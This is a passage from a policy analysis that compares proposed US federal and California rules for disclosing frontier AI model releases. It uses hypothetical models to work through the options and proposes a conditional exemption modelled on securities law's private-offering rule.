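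Large developers would also have a year to publish their safety frameworks, while the clause on state law has no delayed start. If the clause took effect immediately, California's requirement to publish a framework could lapse for a year before the federal one began. Bullock also worries about blocking future state laws as AI becomes more dangerous, a greater concern for a clause with no end date.

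### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic's proposal to lower the computation threshold to 10^25 operations for large developers would not affect Heron, but it would cover Wren if a large company had made it. Wren is the imagined model with 30 million users that falls just below the present threshold. Under California's other rules, that company would then have to publish a report whether it supplied Wren to five firms or to everyone. A developer could still avoid the report by keeping the model internal.

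In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not require outside evaluators to have a government licence, and officials could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already in Congress.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue a provisional order barring a developer from supplying a model, or using it internally, for up to 45 days. Courts could normally review the order only after the Secretary had issued a final one, though the developer could get a hearing within the department before then. A provisional order could also apply to particular users, so the Secretary could turn a broad release into a restricted one by cutting off everyone except 52 approved organisations.

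Anthropic's approach better protects developers against a mistaken order, while the FRONTIER Act lets officials act faster in an emergency. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws. The company called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

### An exemption with conditions

A law could also exempt small releases from public reporting if they meet certain conditions. US securities law has long exempted private share offerings, whereas a company must normally register a public offering and disclose information about its business.

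The Supreme Court explained the exemption for private offerings in *SEC v. Ralston Purina* (1953). Ralston Purina, an animal-feed company, had sold shares to hundreds of its employees without registering the offer. It said it had chosen "key employees", but they included a stock clerk, an electrician and a stenographer. The Court held that the exemption depends on whether the buyers can "fend for themselves", and that the company had to prove they could. Ralston Purina had not shown that these employees had the kind of information that registration would have given them. The Court also refused to settle the question by counting buyers.

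Applied to AI, this test would let a developer withhold its public report if it could show that every recipient was able to use the model safely and had seen the full risk assessment. The 52 organisations might qualify if they were experienced security teams, but five careless firms would not. The developer could hardly prove this for 12,000 business customers, and could never do so for people who download the weights, because it wouldn't know who they were.

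The comparison fails in an important respect because an investor who buys bad shares mostly loses their own money, whereas an AI model can harm people who never received it. If one of Heron's banks used the model to test a payment network and accidentally shut it down, shops across the country would lose sales. Even if the bank understood the risk, the shopkeepers would have had no chance to read the assessment or refuse.

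Experience makes an investor less likely to be cheated, but it lets a hacker do more damage with a model. Vetting therefore has to cover recipients' intentions and security as well as their expertise.

Someone would have to protect people outside the deal. The FRONTIER Act partly does this by sending the delayed report to the Commerce Department, but it doesn't require the developer to vet the recipients or show them the report. A better exemption would require all three steps before anyone got access. It would also require the developer to report any leak, and it would expire after a fixed period unless officials renewed it, so that a preview could not stay private for years.

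### Four uses of Heron under each proposal

The table shows the main duty each proposal would impose on each use of Heron. The last row assumes that California adopted the conditional exemption and otherwise kept its current law.

| Proposal | Internal use | 52 organisations | 12,000 business customers | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-based rule | Regular disclosures | Regular disclosures | Regular disclosures | Regular disclosures |
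| June draft | Safety framework and audits | Public report | Public report | Public report |
| FRONTIER Act | Confidential summaries | Report, possibly confidential | Public report, in nearly all cases | Public report |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Information on request | Federal testing first | Federal testing first | Federal testing first |
| Anthropic's lower threshold, in California | Confidential summaries | Public report | Public report | Public report |
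| Conditional exemption, in California | Confidential summaries | Confidential report, if the recipients qualify | Public report | Public report |

The company-based rule would do the least to discourage small releases. Heron's developer would have to make its regular disclosures anyway, so supplying 52 organisations would add little to the cost. The Risk Evaluation Act would discourage small releases, because supplying even one customer would trigger a federal test and a delay. A developer expecting little revenue from a small group might keep a model like Heron internal instead.

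The conditional exemption would replace the cost of publication with the cost of vetting, which grows with every recipient. If vetting cost $5,000 per recipient, a developer would spend $260,000 to vet 52 organisations and $60 million to vet 12,000 customers. Most developers would therefore use the exemption only for small groups, even if the law did not limit the number of recipients.

Selling the banks a list of flaws that Heron had found, instead of access to the model, would avoid every rule that depends on access. The FRONTIER Act would treat this as internal use and require only confidential summaries, and the Risk Evaluation Act's ban would not apply. The company-based rule would still require the developer's regular disclosures, because it depends on the company's spending.
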